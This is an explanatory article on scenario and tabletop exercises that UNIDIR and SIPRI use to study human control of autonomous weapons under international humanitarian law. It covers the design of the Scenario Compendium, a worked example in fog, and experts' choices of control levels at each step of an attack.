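# Scenario exercises on human control of autonomous weapons, and their part in making international norms

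## Autonomous weapons, human control and scenario exercises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Since 2013, governments have been discussing how much control people must keep over such weapons and whether to ban some of them. Part of that work consists of scenario exercises, structured sessions in which officers, lawyers, engineers or diplomats judge or act on an invented but realistic military situation. Two research institutes appear often in this field: the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN institute in Geneva, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body in Sweden.

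### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) gives SIPRI's working definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can find and choose its own targets and attack them with nobody stepping in. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person watches it and can override it, because by default it needs no human input to choose a target or to strike.

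One example already in service is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. Loitering munitions fly over an area searching for a target and then strike it. A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, uses the Harpy in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) to show how people and machine divide the work. People decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match has to be. The weapon does the rest after launch, including selecting which radar to hit.

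Whoever launches a Harpy knows what kind of target it will destroy, but which radar it hits, and where and when, depends on which enemy crew switches its set on while the weapon is overhead. Bruun explains that the sensors and software in such weapons match the surroundings against a target profile that people programmed beforehand, so the environment provides part of the trigger for the strike. People can therefore make parts of the decision to use force much earlier than with other weapons, when they may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike.

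UN documents usually use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses in Geneva. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and technical parts that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits that description if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a revised version by consensus. The components now need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the looser wording could cover sensors and data-processing tools that merely might supply a weapon with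 data. In a modern network, the components that find, check and strike a target can change from one engagement to the next, so people could not always say beforehand which components make up "the weapon".

SIPRI leaves out the word "lethal". It reasons that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and on its effects, whatever its design, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy property.

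### The rules an attacker must follow

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and its duties fall on people and states. Four of its rules come up in almost every exercise. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, UNIDIR, 2026) takes the wording of these rules from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

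Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians and every feasible step to avoid or at least reduce harm to them, including checking that the target is a military one. Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat (out of the fight), which covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, is defenceless because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, or clearly shows an intention to surrender.

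Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to review each new weapon while they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. They must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

Most of these rules apply to one attack at a time, and the gap between launch and strike makes them harder to apply. Striking a radar on a bare hilltop requires a very different proportionality judgement from striking the same model beside a block of flats. The crew that launches a radar-hunting weapon may not know which of the two will be transmitting.

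Lawyers disagree about when the legality of a strike must be checked. According to Sari's Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that legal judgements belong to human beings, so users must satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. That is realistic only with tight limits on targets, duration, area and situation, which the ICRC recommends. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and at activation there is no particular object yet, so some of the checking has to happen afterwards. The system could hand the decision back to a person, but this slows the attack and defeats much of the purpose. It could do the checking itself, though weighing proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or its designers could make it disengage whenever a strike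 would raise a legal question it cannot handle, which would make it significantly less useful militarily.

The disagreement is serious because, on Sari's reading, the ICRC's premise would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. On either view, though, much depends on what the user could foresee about the area, the time and the objects likely to be there.

### Levels of involvement and the quality of control

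The human part in an attack is commonly graded on four levels. Under direct control, a person performs the task. With a person in the loop, the machine prepares the action but cannot proceed until the person approves it. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Off the loop, or out of the loop, no person takes part in the task. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that no formal taxonomy of levels exists for autonomous weapons, and suggest the three "loop" labels as a common approach.

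The level of human control can change during an attack. A drone might search for vehicles without human involvement but need approval before it fires. UNIDIR's tabletop exercises, reported in 2021, therefore divided the attack into the steps of a targeting cycle (find, fix and track, target, engage, assess) and considered the human role at each step.

Even labelling every step gives little information about how good the human control is. One example is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which defends military bases by shooting down incoming fire. Representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts discussed it at an ICRC meeting, recorded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it and can switch it off at any time, which puts a person on the loop. But participants asked whether such defences work too fast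 for anyone to intervene. A speaker answered that the C-RAM runs only for limited periods. This reduces the time during which something can go wrong, but does not give the operator more time to react.

Much of the protection in this case came from the weapon's design and limits on its use. The C-RAM's computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates the zones in which it may fire, and rounds that miss self-destruct. The speaker knew of no reported incident of collateral damage in 11 years. This is one speaker's account of a defensive weapon that fires at munitions, so it is weak evidence about weapons that search for vehicles or people. It does show that supervision was only one of the ways people controlled this weapon.

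One operator might have to approve every strike, but with only six seconds for each and nothing to see except a map marker reading "match: 94%". Another might have live video, ten minutes and a legal adviser in the room. Both are in the loop, but the first is badly exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. A weapon with nobody in the loop, confined for twenty minutes to an empty stretch of sea and to one class of warship, might leave its user with a better idea of what will happen than the first operator has.

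Human control is better understood as people's ability to anticipate, limit and answer for what a weapon does, whether through design choices, limits on use or supervision. UN drafts have used the longer phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, Pakistan's delegation offered a way to distinguish judgement from control, which the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 described in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the feasible precautions have been taken. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

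### Why talk in the abstract stalls

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They later gave the subject to the GGE. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair then produced successive drafts, known as the rolling text. Many delegations favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit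 some autonomous weapons or uses and restrict all the others. This approach is not part of the group's formal mandate, and states disagree on what belongs in each tier. In November 2026 the parties extended the talks by two years without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

In 2019 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus that the right kind and amount of human involvement depends on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The rolling text of June 2026 again listed operational context as a factor. States can easily accept this because it leaves open what any particular context requires. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegations still debating what "operational context" means at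 their September 2025 session. Sari reports repeated complaints that the phrase is vague, but would leave it undefined if the group cannot agree on the detail, because a poor definition could mislead states when they develop their own rules.

States find it hard to name limits in the abstract because the limits depend heavily on the weapon and where it is used. Bruun calls this the context-dependency problem. People also have different weapons in mind. A delegate thinking of a ship's missile defences and another thinking of a drone that hunts people through a city will disagree about "autonomous weapons", and each may be right about the weapon they have in mind.

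A scenario gives participants the same weapon, target and surroundings to consider. The organiser can then change one operational variable, such as visibility or the presence of civilians, and see whose answer changes. SIPRI's 2024 exercise varied the weapon, the target and the setting in this way. Participants also have to say where a limit comes from. One may think the law already requires it, while another wants it on ethical grounds or because commanders would be unwise to operate without it. The weak point is generalising from a case to a rule. Bruun suggests that limits found in specific scenarios can "arguably" be generalised, and the caution is warranted, because participants who agree about one munition over one road may still disagree about munitions in general.

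### What each kind of exercise can observe

Exercises differ in the tasks participants do, and so in what an organiser can learn from them. Suppose a loitering munition is searching for radars near a town when jamming cuts its link to the operator. The weapon is now in a communication-denied environment, and someone needs to have decided in advance whether it should carry on.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario with a facilitator, and no forces or equipment move. The organiser collects their opinions and the reasons for them. Lawyers and diplomats can take part without special training, and a group can discuss several variations of the scenario in a day. But participants face no consequences for a wrong answer, and some may be giving a government's official position.

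In a wargame, players face the consequences of their choices in later turns. If one side orders its munitions to continue without a communications link, the other may respond by moving its radars into a town. The organiser can see what players decide, including how readily they drop a safeguard once they are losing. But because each game unfolds differently, it is hard to say what caused a given choice.

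Operator experiments measure how people behave at a simulated console. The researcher varies the time they have or the machine's error rate, and records how often they approve a false match and how long they take. This method suits the study of automation bias, because people are poor at recognising their own. A lawyer at a tabletop exercise can say that an operator ought to reject a doubtful match within ten seconds, but an experiment can test whether operators manage it. The method's limitations are that the task is narrow and the participants are often not soldiers.

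A live trial tests real equipment in the field. It can show whether a sensor can distinguish a radar van from a delivery van in rain, or what a munition does when its communications link drops. Live trials are expensive, so they cover few conditions, and no one tests a live weapon among civilians.

### The exercises in order

- June 2020: SIPRI and the ICRC publish *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on the practical elements of human control.
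- 2021: UNIDIR publishes the summary report of its tabletop exercises on the human element in autonomous weapons.
- 22–23 January 2024: SIPRI brings military lawyers, policy advisers and other experts to Stockholm to discuss two invented loitering munitions.
- 2024–2025: UNIDIR studies how states and experts apply IHL to autonomous weapons, and holds regional consultations that include scenario-based exercises.
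- September 2025 to January 2026: UNIDIR consults military, technical, legal and academic experts on the *Scenario Compendium*, a set of ready-made scenarios that it publishes later in 2026 for governments to run themselves.

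## How a scenario is built

Persi Paoli and colleagues published UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium* on 15 June 2026. It is the most complete published design for this kind of exercise, with nearly 300 pages that include 43 invented military situations, a template for writing more, and instructions for running a session. It contains no findings because UNIDIR leaves governments to run the scenarios themselves. The findings a session can produce therefore depend partly on UNIDIR's material and partly on what the organiser adds to it.

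### From a list of operations to 43 scenarios

The Compendium grew out of UNIDIR's earlier consultations with governments. The report on those consultations, *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), has a concluding section on the value of scenario exercises. For the new project, UNIDIR convened separate groups of experts for land, sea and air warfare, then brought the three groups together near the end. Persi Paoli and colleagues thank 23 of the experts by name, and four more people, two of them anonymous, for legal feedback. Eight European governments, South Korea and Microsoft supported the work.

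The experts began by trying to list every type of military operation that might involve force, whether or not anyone would expect an autonomous weapon to take part. The list has five main categories for land, six for sea and five for air, plus a group of operations in which force is secondary, such as hostage rescue and the protection of dams. Each category has subcategories. "Ground manoeuvre", for instance, includes defensive operations, which include area defence, counterattacks and so on. The experts then proposed concrete situations for entries on the list, and UNIDIR's staff developed these into full scenarios. Each group tested a sample from its own domain before everyone reviewed the whole catalogue.

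Starting from operations makes it harder to pick only cases that favor autonomous weapons, or only cases that count against them. But nobody drew the scenarios at random or weighted them by how often such operations happen, so if groups demanded a human veto in 30 of the 43, that would not mean that 70% of real operations need one.

The catalogue has 29 scenarios for international armed conflict (10 on land, 11 at sea and 8 in the air) and 14 for conflict between a state and an armed group (5 on land, 4 at sea and 5 in the air). The international scenarios are set in the Sigma war between two neighbouring coastal states, Alpha and Beta. Alpha has better technology, while Beta has larger forces. Both have autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and neither is winning. The other 14 scenarios are set five years after that war. Alpha now holds most of the land the two states had contested,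 and is fighting the Delta Armed Group, an insurgent movement whose cells live among civilians. Beta has stayed out, but has warned Alpha not to pursue anyone across the border.

UNIDIR left out how the Sigma war began and who was in the right, so delegates have no account of either to argue about. Reusing the geography also lets a group change the legal setting while keeping the same map. For example, AIR-305 is a strike on a senior officer of Beta's army, and AIR-354 is a strike on a senior insurgent commander. In AIR-354, users must also work out how the weapon would recognise one particular person, how it would treat civilian vehicles in the same convoy, and whether it could tell that a civilian had begun taking a direct part in the fighting.

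### The parts of the template

Every scenario opens with a short header giving its number, the type of conflict, the category of operation and the place. The narrative follows, ending when force is imminent. In Land-102, Alpha is waiting for a Beta supply convoy of two military cargo trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which one. Civilian cars share the road, and the convoy is nearing a canal bridge, where Alpha wants to strike it before it reaches a more populated stretch.

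The narrative stops before anyone chooses a weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues tell people writing their own scenarios to stop there too, and describe the autonomous weapon as only one possible means of delivering force. The scenario then gives the mission, the targets and any limits on the commander's authority. For example, Alpha's forces may destroy the convoy, but may engage only military objectives they have positively identified.

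Next, a table lists the options for using an autonomous weapon, with the weapon's role, its function in the mission, the likely targets and the main operational risks for each. In Land-102, a weapon could attack the armoured escorts and confirmed military trucks at the bridge, or search for the one commercial vehicle carrying the valuable load, though it might never conclusively identify that vehicle. The table includes only uses that deliver force, which excludes drones used only for surveillance. UNIDIR neither ranks the options nor judges whether they are lawful or feasible. Some critics fear that scenarios normalise the weapons, and the Compendium carries a notice that including a use does not endorse it.

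Each operational variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. One variable in Land-102 is how easily Alpha can tell the vehicles apart. In the favourable version, the escorts look clearly different from civilian vehicles. In the adverse version, the military trucks resemble ordinary freight lorries. In the uncertain version, emissions from a vehicle suggest a military load without proving it. Having a separate uncertain version is good design, because a commander who knows that civilians are driving within the convoy has a different problem from one who cannot find out, and under IHL a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that every new scenario include one variable for the quality of intelligence and one for the risk to civilians.

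The last part is a list of legal questions, grouped under distinction, precautions, proportionality and any other rules the scenario raises. A few more questions apply to all 43 scenarios, including what the commander needs to know before deciding to deploy the weapon, and whether the weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same effect.

The lists of questions are uneven, so a facilitator should read them before the session. Land-101, an attack on apartment buildings, includes a question that Land-103 lacks, on whether IHL requires a human to carry out the tasks that reduce harm to civilians, and on what legal basis. One question in AIR-355, which concerns a gathering of insurgents in a city, looks like a leftover from another scenario. It is about sparing civilians when the weapon engages "the source of heavy fire", but nobody in the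 narrative is shooting.

### Running a session

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest eight steps, which an organiser can fit to a short internal meeting or a workshop of several days:

1. Decide what the exercise is for, such as testing a policy or assessing a particular weapon.
2. Choose the type of conflict, the domain and the scenario.
3. Establish the baseline by reading the background, fixing the starting version of each variable and adding any national rules that apply.
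4. Choose one option for using the weapon, and confirm its targets and intended effect.
5. Analyse how the law applies, what human judgement and control the context calls for, and which safeguards and technical capabilities the mission needs.
6. Change one or more variables, or the option, and reassess.
7. Compare the answers across options, domains, levels of difficulty or countries.
8. Record the findings, including whatever remains unclear.

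A defence ministry that already has a weapon, or is developing one, can also run the analysis in the other direction, starting from the weapon's characteristics and asking what lawful use it would have in the scenario. In the convoy scenario, the ministry might conclude that it could use its munition against the armoured escorts but should not use it against the commercial vehicles.

Planners can also start from the effect they want and work back to what the weapon would need to achieve it lawfully. To stop the one truck with the valuable load, the weapon might need sensors that can tell that truck from its neighbours, a communications link that survives jamming, and boundaries precise enough to keep it away from a village. The resulting specification is useful to people who buy weapons, but it is poor evidence that anyone could build one. Lawyers can write "must recognise surrender reliably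 in all weathers" without knowing whether any sensor can, so the exercise needs engineers who are willing to say when a requirement can't be met.

The facilitator manages procedure but does not contribute to the substance of the discussion. UNIDIR's guidance is strictest about recording changes to a scenario. Users may change anything, but the facilitator must record every change and keep it separate from the original, so that nobody later attributes a conclusion to the wrong facts. The facilitator should also make unstated assumptions explicit, give each profession a fair share of the discussion, and avoid steering the group towards a conclusion. The written record should leave out who said what unless the participants have agreed otherwise.

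In international sessions, UNIDIR encourages states to indicate whether a view is a national position, a hypothetical analysis or exploratory reasoning. Anyone who cites the results later needs to know this, because a diplomat who is exploring an idea has not committed a government to it.

When discussion drifts into general political debate about autonomous weapons, the facilitator is supposed to bring it back to the mission, the intended effect, the law and the appropriate human control. This keeps the session useful, but it could skew the results. A delegate who thinks that no machine should ever select a human being as a target holds that view about every scenario, and a strict facilitator might treat it as drift. The record would then overstate how comfortable the group was with the weapon.

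The eight steps also include no vote, rating scale or questionnaire. The facilitator summarises agreement and disagreement in words, so two facilitators could summarise the same discussion differently.

### Land-103: an assault in fog

Alpha's advance through the Sigma Mountains has reached a prepared Beta position of trenches, bunkers and anti-vehicle obstacles. A reinforced battalion holds it, with anti-armour teams covering the approaches and a command post in a hardened shelter near the second trench line. Alpha must open a lane through a front of about 500 metres, and may not fire beyond that sector. The nearest settlement is hours away. Fog on the heights has cut visibility to a few hundred metres and is degrading the sensors. It also hides Alpha's troops, and their commander thinks waiting would give Beta time to strengthen the line.

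Persi Paoli and colleagues give four options for an autonomous weapon: suppressing the first trench line before the breach, destroying the command post, attacking the anti-armour teams, or covering the engineers as they move forward. They also give seven variables:

| Variable | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Several sensors confirm which bunkers are occupied and where the command post is | Fog and terrain leave both unclear | Reports conflict on whether troops have left bunkers or moved the command post |
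| Risk to civilians | No civilians in the sector | Protected personnel are unexpectedly present | There may be a small military medical post, with people who are hors de combat among the troops |
| Visibility | Stable weather allows steady observation | Fog and wind distort heat and sound readings | Weather changes during the attack |
| Defences | Fixed, and mapped with moderate confidence | Little information on their type or location | Only partly mapped |
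| Terrain | Allows a concealed approach | Uneven ground and narrow approaches restrict movement | Rocks and shell damage alter the expected routes |
| Electronic interference | None confirmed | Strong interference with communications and surveillance | Intermittent interference with sensors |
| Timing | Early action prevents reinforcement | Delay lets Beta strengthen the line | Nobody knows how long the fog will give cover |

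Seven variables with three versions each give 2,187 combinations, or 8,748 across the four options. Discussing every combination for a single option would take 729 hours at twenty minutes each. Some combinations are impossible, such as clear weather with intelligence spoiled by fog, but most are not. UNIDIR advises starting from the baseline and adding difficulty gradually. A group that changed one variable at a time would need only 15 discussions, one for the baseline and 14 for the alternatives, but it would miss any problem that appears only when two things go wrong together.

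Suppose a group chooses to suppress the first trench line and wants to know how fog and the possible medical post affect the control it needs. UNIDIR supplies neither a weapon nor answers, so those given here are illustrative. The group adds a loitering munition with daylight and heat cameras. The munition may search the 500-metre sector for twenty minutes and strike occupied bunkers. The operator is "on the loop", watching the munition's video and able to call off any attack. The facilitator records these details as the group's additions.

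**Clear weather, no medical post.** The group sets all seven variables to favourable. The narrative includes fog, so the facilitator notes the change. The first legal question is what the weapon treats as a target: soldiers, trenches, equipment or bunkers. Because the group has chosen occupied bunkers, the commander can check each one against the surveillance before launch. The limits on area and time rule out most other things the weapon might hit.

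The commander cannot check in advance who will have surrendered or been hurt by the time the munition dives. Ten minutes into the assault, a bunker may hold only wounded men. So even in the best conditions, the operator needs a clear enough picture to recognise this and enough time to stop the strike. The scenario also raises the rule against denial of quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. Lawyers in the group would have to decide whether it would break that rule to use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender and that nobody can stop.

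**Fog, no medical post.** The group now changes visibility to adverse and leaves everything else the same. The operator is still on the loop but relies on the munition's own cameras, so fog obscures the operator's view as well as the weapon's. Whether a person can intervene now matters less than what the weapon does when the images deteriorate. Someone has to decide before launch what level of uncertainty will make the weapon break off the attack.

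The group might demand a second kind of sensor, or restrict the munition to bunkers that Alpha confirmed while the air was clear. It might also tell the commander to wait, although that would mean losing the cover and giving Beta more time. An officer could fairly object that artillery crews firing into the same fog would not see anyone surrendering either. That is relevant to UNIDIR's question about reliability compared with non-autonomous weapons, but so is the fact that a gun crew chooses when and where each shell falls, whereas the munition makes that choice at some point in the next twenty minutes.

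When the fog has cleared and there may be a medical post in the trench, the operator can look for a red cross or red crescent, or for people carrying stretchers. UNIDIR's questions include whether the weapon's training data covered the emblem in local use. Most of the control now lies in planning. Before launch, somebody must try to confirm or rule out the reported medical post and decide how much doubt is enough to hold back. The scenario gives no location for the suspected post, so the group must either invent one and put the surrounding stretch of trench off limits, or consider closing the whole sector to the weapon.

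The variable also raises a legal difficulty. It is called "risk to civilians", but it introduces wounded soldiers and military medics. The proportionality rule, as the Compendium quotes it, covers harm to civilians and civilian objects, yet Land-103's question on proportionality includes "the need to account for persons classified as hors de combat". The group must decide whether wounded soldiers belong in the proportionality assessment before it can discuss who should repeat that assessment just before a strike.

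When the scenario adds fog and a possible medical post, neither the munition nor the operator can check for the emblem. The group might require the operator to approve each strike, but the operator would be relying on the same grey picture. Information from another source, such as a patrol close enough to see the trench, would help more. Without it, the group could limit the munition to confirmed bunkers well away from any likely medical post, or reject the weapon for this task.

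If fog were the only change, the group could perhaps accept the weapon with a strict rule for breaking off the attack, and if the medical post were the only change, the operator could look for it. With both, the operator can't look for the post because of the fog, and the group has to ask whether the commander knew enough to launch in the first place. Making the changes one at a time would not have raised that question. A published result of only "Land-103 requires human supervision" is therefore close to useless. Readers also need the option, the weapon and the version of all seven variables.

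The group would not have reached this point using the scenario's legal questions alone. Fourteen of them are about whether the weapon can detect, identify, assess or verify something, and none is about whether a person has to do it. The general prompt in step five introduces human control. If a facilitator handed out only the pages for Land-103, the group might discuss sensors at length and barely mention the operator.

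### What UNIDIR leaves blank

Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately left out the weapon's specifications, military doctrine and the rules of engagement. A government can add its own in private, and one that owns no autonomous weapons can still take part. The scenarios use the expert group's December 2025 definition, which the group has since revised. Persi Paoli and colleagues had expected the wording to change and said the scenarios would remain usable. That seems right for Land-103, where nothing that happens in the trenches depends on the exact wording.

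The Compendium also argues that leaving out details of the weapons keeps analyses by different countries comparable. The starting facts are comparable, but the conclusions may not be, because delegations may still have different weapons in mind. For example, they may disagree about the effect of fog because they are imagining different cameras. SIPRI's 2024 exercise, by contrast, specified the weapons in full. An organiser using the Compendium can get some of the same benefit by giving every group the same one-page description of a weapon, though the comparison then holds only for that weapon.

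Airwars' *Workshop Report* (2024) describes a military workshop in a neighbouring field, explosive weapons. The workshop's two scenarios prompted discussion of weapon types, command relationships and the tension between a mission's demands and its practicalities. The report calls such exercises "always imperfect renditions of operational reality".

Leaving out the rules of engagement is a particular problem for studying human control, because those rules are among the main ways people control an autonomous weapon. According to the background to the land scenarios, each side has rules on how certain a soldier must be of a target, when a weapon may attack autonomously, and when someone must abort or override the attack because of electronic interference, but the content of those rules is left blank. In a national exercise this can be useful, because officers who try to fill the gap with their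 own country's rules may discover that they have none for a jammed munition. At an international meeting, delegates may be unable to disclose their rules, so the group has to make some up.

The scenarios also omit legal answers for a reason. UNIDIR's earlier studies found that many disputes about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements over IHL, but that states still wanted practical measures for complying with it. A catalogue that gave a verdict on every scenario would have lost the support of some of those states at once. The omission disadvantages users who have few lawyers. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend the scenarios especially to states with limited modelling capabilities, and list training legal advisers among their purposes, but trainees have no model analysis to check their work against. Two or three conflicting expert opinions on a few scenarios would have helped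 them without committing UNIDIR to any one view.

### Use since the launch

In an early notice, UNIDIR (2026) called the work a field manual and said it would be published in April. The institute scheduled a preview for 3 March for delegates to the expert group in Geneva. After the launch, UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) announced briefings, training programmes, workshops in individual countries and a digital version that would let users customise the scenarios.

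The only specific use on record since then is a set of four workshops during the expert group's next session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed them for 8:30 to 10:00 each morning from 31 August to 3 September 2026, with different scenarios each day from both kinds of conflict. Any delegate to the group could attend, first come, first served. Delegates who choose to attend are not a representative sample of governments, and ninety minutes is enough for perhaps four settings of a single scenario. In mid-September, the newest items on UNIDIR's website did not include a report of the participants' conclusions.

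## Scoring human control at each step of an attack

The Compendium includes no vote, but experts did something close to voting in six earlier UNIDIR tabletop exercises, held between September 2020 and June 2021. They chose a level of human control for every step of an attack. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, counted 198 participants from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the others as independent experts. Each exercise was for a different region, and the series took place online (United Nations, 2021).

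Most governments at the Geneva talks already agreed that human involvement had to mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they disagreed on how much more. UNIDIR hoped that experts would get further by considering one step of one attack at a time.

### The iceberg

The exercises built on a model from *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), which depicts military decision-making as an iceberg. The strike is the visible tip, and below it are all the decisions that people make before anyone deploys a weapon.

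First, political leaders decide that military action is necessary and set its aims. Strategic commanders turn those aims into military objectives. This level also covers the rules of engagement and the categories of target that forces may and may not attack. At the operational level, staff check and rank possible targets, choose weapons, estimate the damage to anything nearby and take the list to a commander for approval. Tactical planners then work out the details of the mission. Forces start searching for the target only after this planning is done.

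The hidden layers can determine who has to approve an attack. One entry in the Spanish edition, UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), is a threshold for civilian casualties. Political authorities set the number of civilian casualties an operation may cause before its commander needs special permission from above. The commander still has to assess proportionality for an attack below the threshold. The model leaves out self-defence and sudden contact between enemy forces, so it doesn't describe a patrol that walks into an ambush.

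After a trial run, UNIDIR limited the exercises to the tip, the execution of a mission, to give participants more time to discuss it in detail. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a second series, on the hidden part, was under development. A UNIDIR publication list (2023) includes no report from that series for 2021 to 2023.

This choice affects how to read the results, because much of people's control over an autonomous weapon comes from the hidden part. Two experts might both say that a weapon can search for targets with nobody involved, and so give the same score, even though only one of them assumes that planners have confined it to an empty valley.

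### Five steps, four levels and four scenarios

UNIDIR divided the execution of a mission into five steps:

- Find: move through the battlefield and use the available information to locate the target.
- Fix and track: use sensors to identify the target positively, keep it in view and monitor its surroundings.
- Target: make the final checks, including the risks, the rules of engagement and the law.
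- Engage: carry out the attack, or suspend or cancel it.
- Assess: judge the effect and decide what to do next, including whether to attack again.

For each step, participants chose the most suitable of the four levels of involvement, from direct control to off the loop. They did this first without a scenario and then for each of four scenarios, making 25 choices per person.

All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, and whether its location was known. They also differed in the risk to civilians and to civilian or dual-use infrastructure. Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations, so four scenarios are too few to separate their effects. If experts relaxed their demands when the location was known and few civilians were at risk, the scores can't show how much each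 condition contributed. Participants also rated how strongly various factors had influenced them, which might have helped, but the summary report does not include those ratings.

The three professions interpreted "most suitable" differently. Technical experts judged whether the technology could do the task, now or in the near future. Military experts judged whether autonomy would bring an advantage, and legal experts whether the law would permit it. UNIDIR wanted the military and legal experts to base their judgements on realistic technology.

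This kept people within their expertise, but it makes the professions' answers hard to compare. If an officer chooses "on the loop" for a step and a lawyer chooses "direct control", they may not disagree. The officer thinks a supervised weapon would be useful, and the lawyer thinks the law requires more than supervision.

### What the experts chose

| Step | Conditions | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | All scenarios | Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop; legal experts preferred in the loop where civilian risk was higher |
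| Target | Higher risk to civilians or property | Legal experts leaned towards direct control; technical and military experts also accepted in the loop |
| Target | Lower risk | All three professions were open to less strict control |
| Engage | Most scenarios | The strictest control of any step |
| Engage | Known location, with little or no risk to civilians or property | Almost evenly divided among all four levels |
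| Assess | All scenarios | Technical and legal experts clustered around direct control or in the loop; military experts spread across in, on and off the loop |

Persi Paoli and colleagues described these tendencies in words and did not publish how many people chose each option. They also did not break down the engage step by profession.

The experts generally allowed the most autonomy in locating and following a target, and wanted the most human control over the attack. One likely reason is that a mistake in the search harms nobody if a person catches it before the attack. The lawyers' extra caution about the search also makes sense, because if a sensor misses a family in the back of a truck, that error affects every later step.

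The split on the engage step is the most striking result. If "almost evenly" means about a quarter for each level, roughly half of the experts would have let the weapon strike without anyone approving that particular attack, and half of those wouldn't have required supervision either. This applied only where the location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, but experts were otherwise strictest about this step.

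Technical and legal experts wanted a person closely involved in assessment, which takes place after the explosion. This step includes the decision to attack again, so a weapon that assessed its own results without supervision could begin a second attack based on its own report.

Experts also said that the right level of human control for one step depends on the levels at the steps before and after it. An operator who must approve a strike has little basis for judgment if the weapon alone found the vehicle, classified it as military and checked for civilians. The same approval is worth much more if another person identified the vehicle. An answer of "in the loop" for the engage step is therefore incomplete without the answers for the other four steps.

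With four levels at each of five steps, there are 1,024 ways to fill in the grid for a single scenario. The published results cover each step separately, so they do not show which combinations people chose. For example, if a quarter of a panel chose "off the loop" at each step, the share who want no human involvement from start to finish could be anywhere from zero to a quarter, depending on whether the same people chose it each time.

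The scenarios gave no information about the attacker's own forces, the enemy's capabilities or the wider operation. Some experts considered this information key to their answers, and any who filled the gaps with their own assumptions were scoring slightly different scenarios.

### When the link fails

Military experts disagreed about weapons that operate without a communications link. Some saw this ability as an important advantage of autonomy. Others objected that the commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing or be able to intervene.

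Legal experts thought a person could keep "legal ownership" of an attack by approving the weapon's actions or by holding a veto over them, depending on the circumstances. But Persi Paoli and colleagues noted that the experts were assuming some form of communication at all times. Without communication, the experts wanted technical and military measures to prevent the weapon from acting unlawfully.

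That assumption matters because losing the link has a different effect at each level. Without the link, a weapon that needs approval before it strikes will not strike, but one that a person only supervises will carry on unless its designers designed it to stop. If it carries on, it is off the loop, even if the experts chose a different level on the score sheet.

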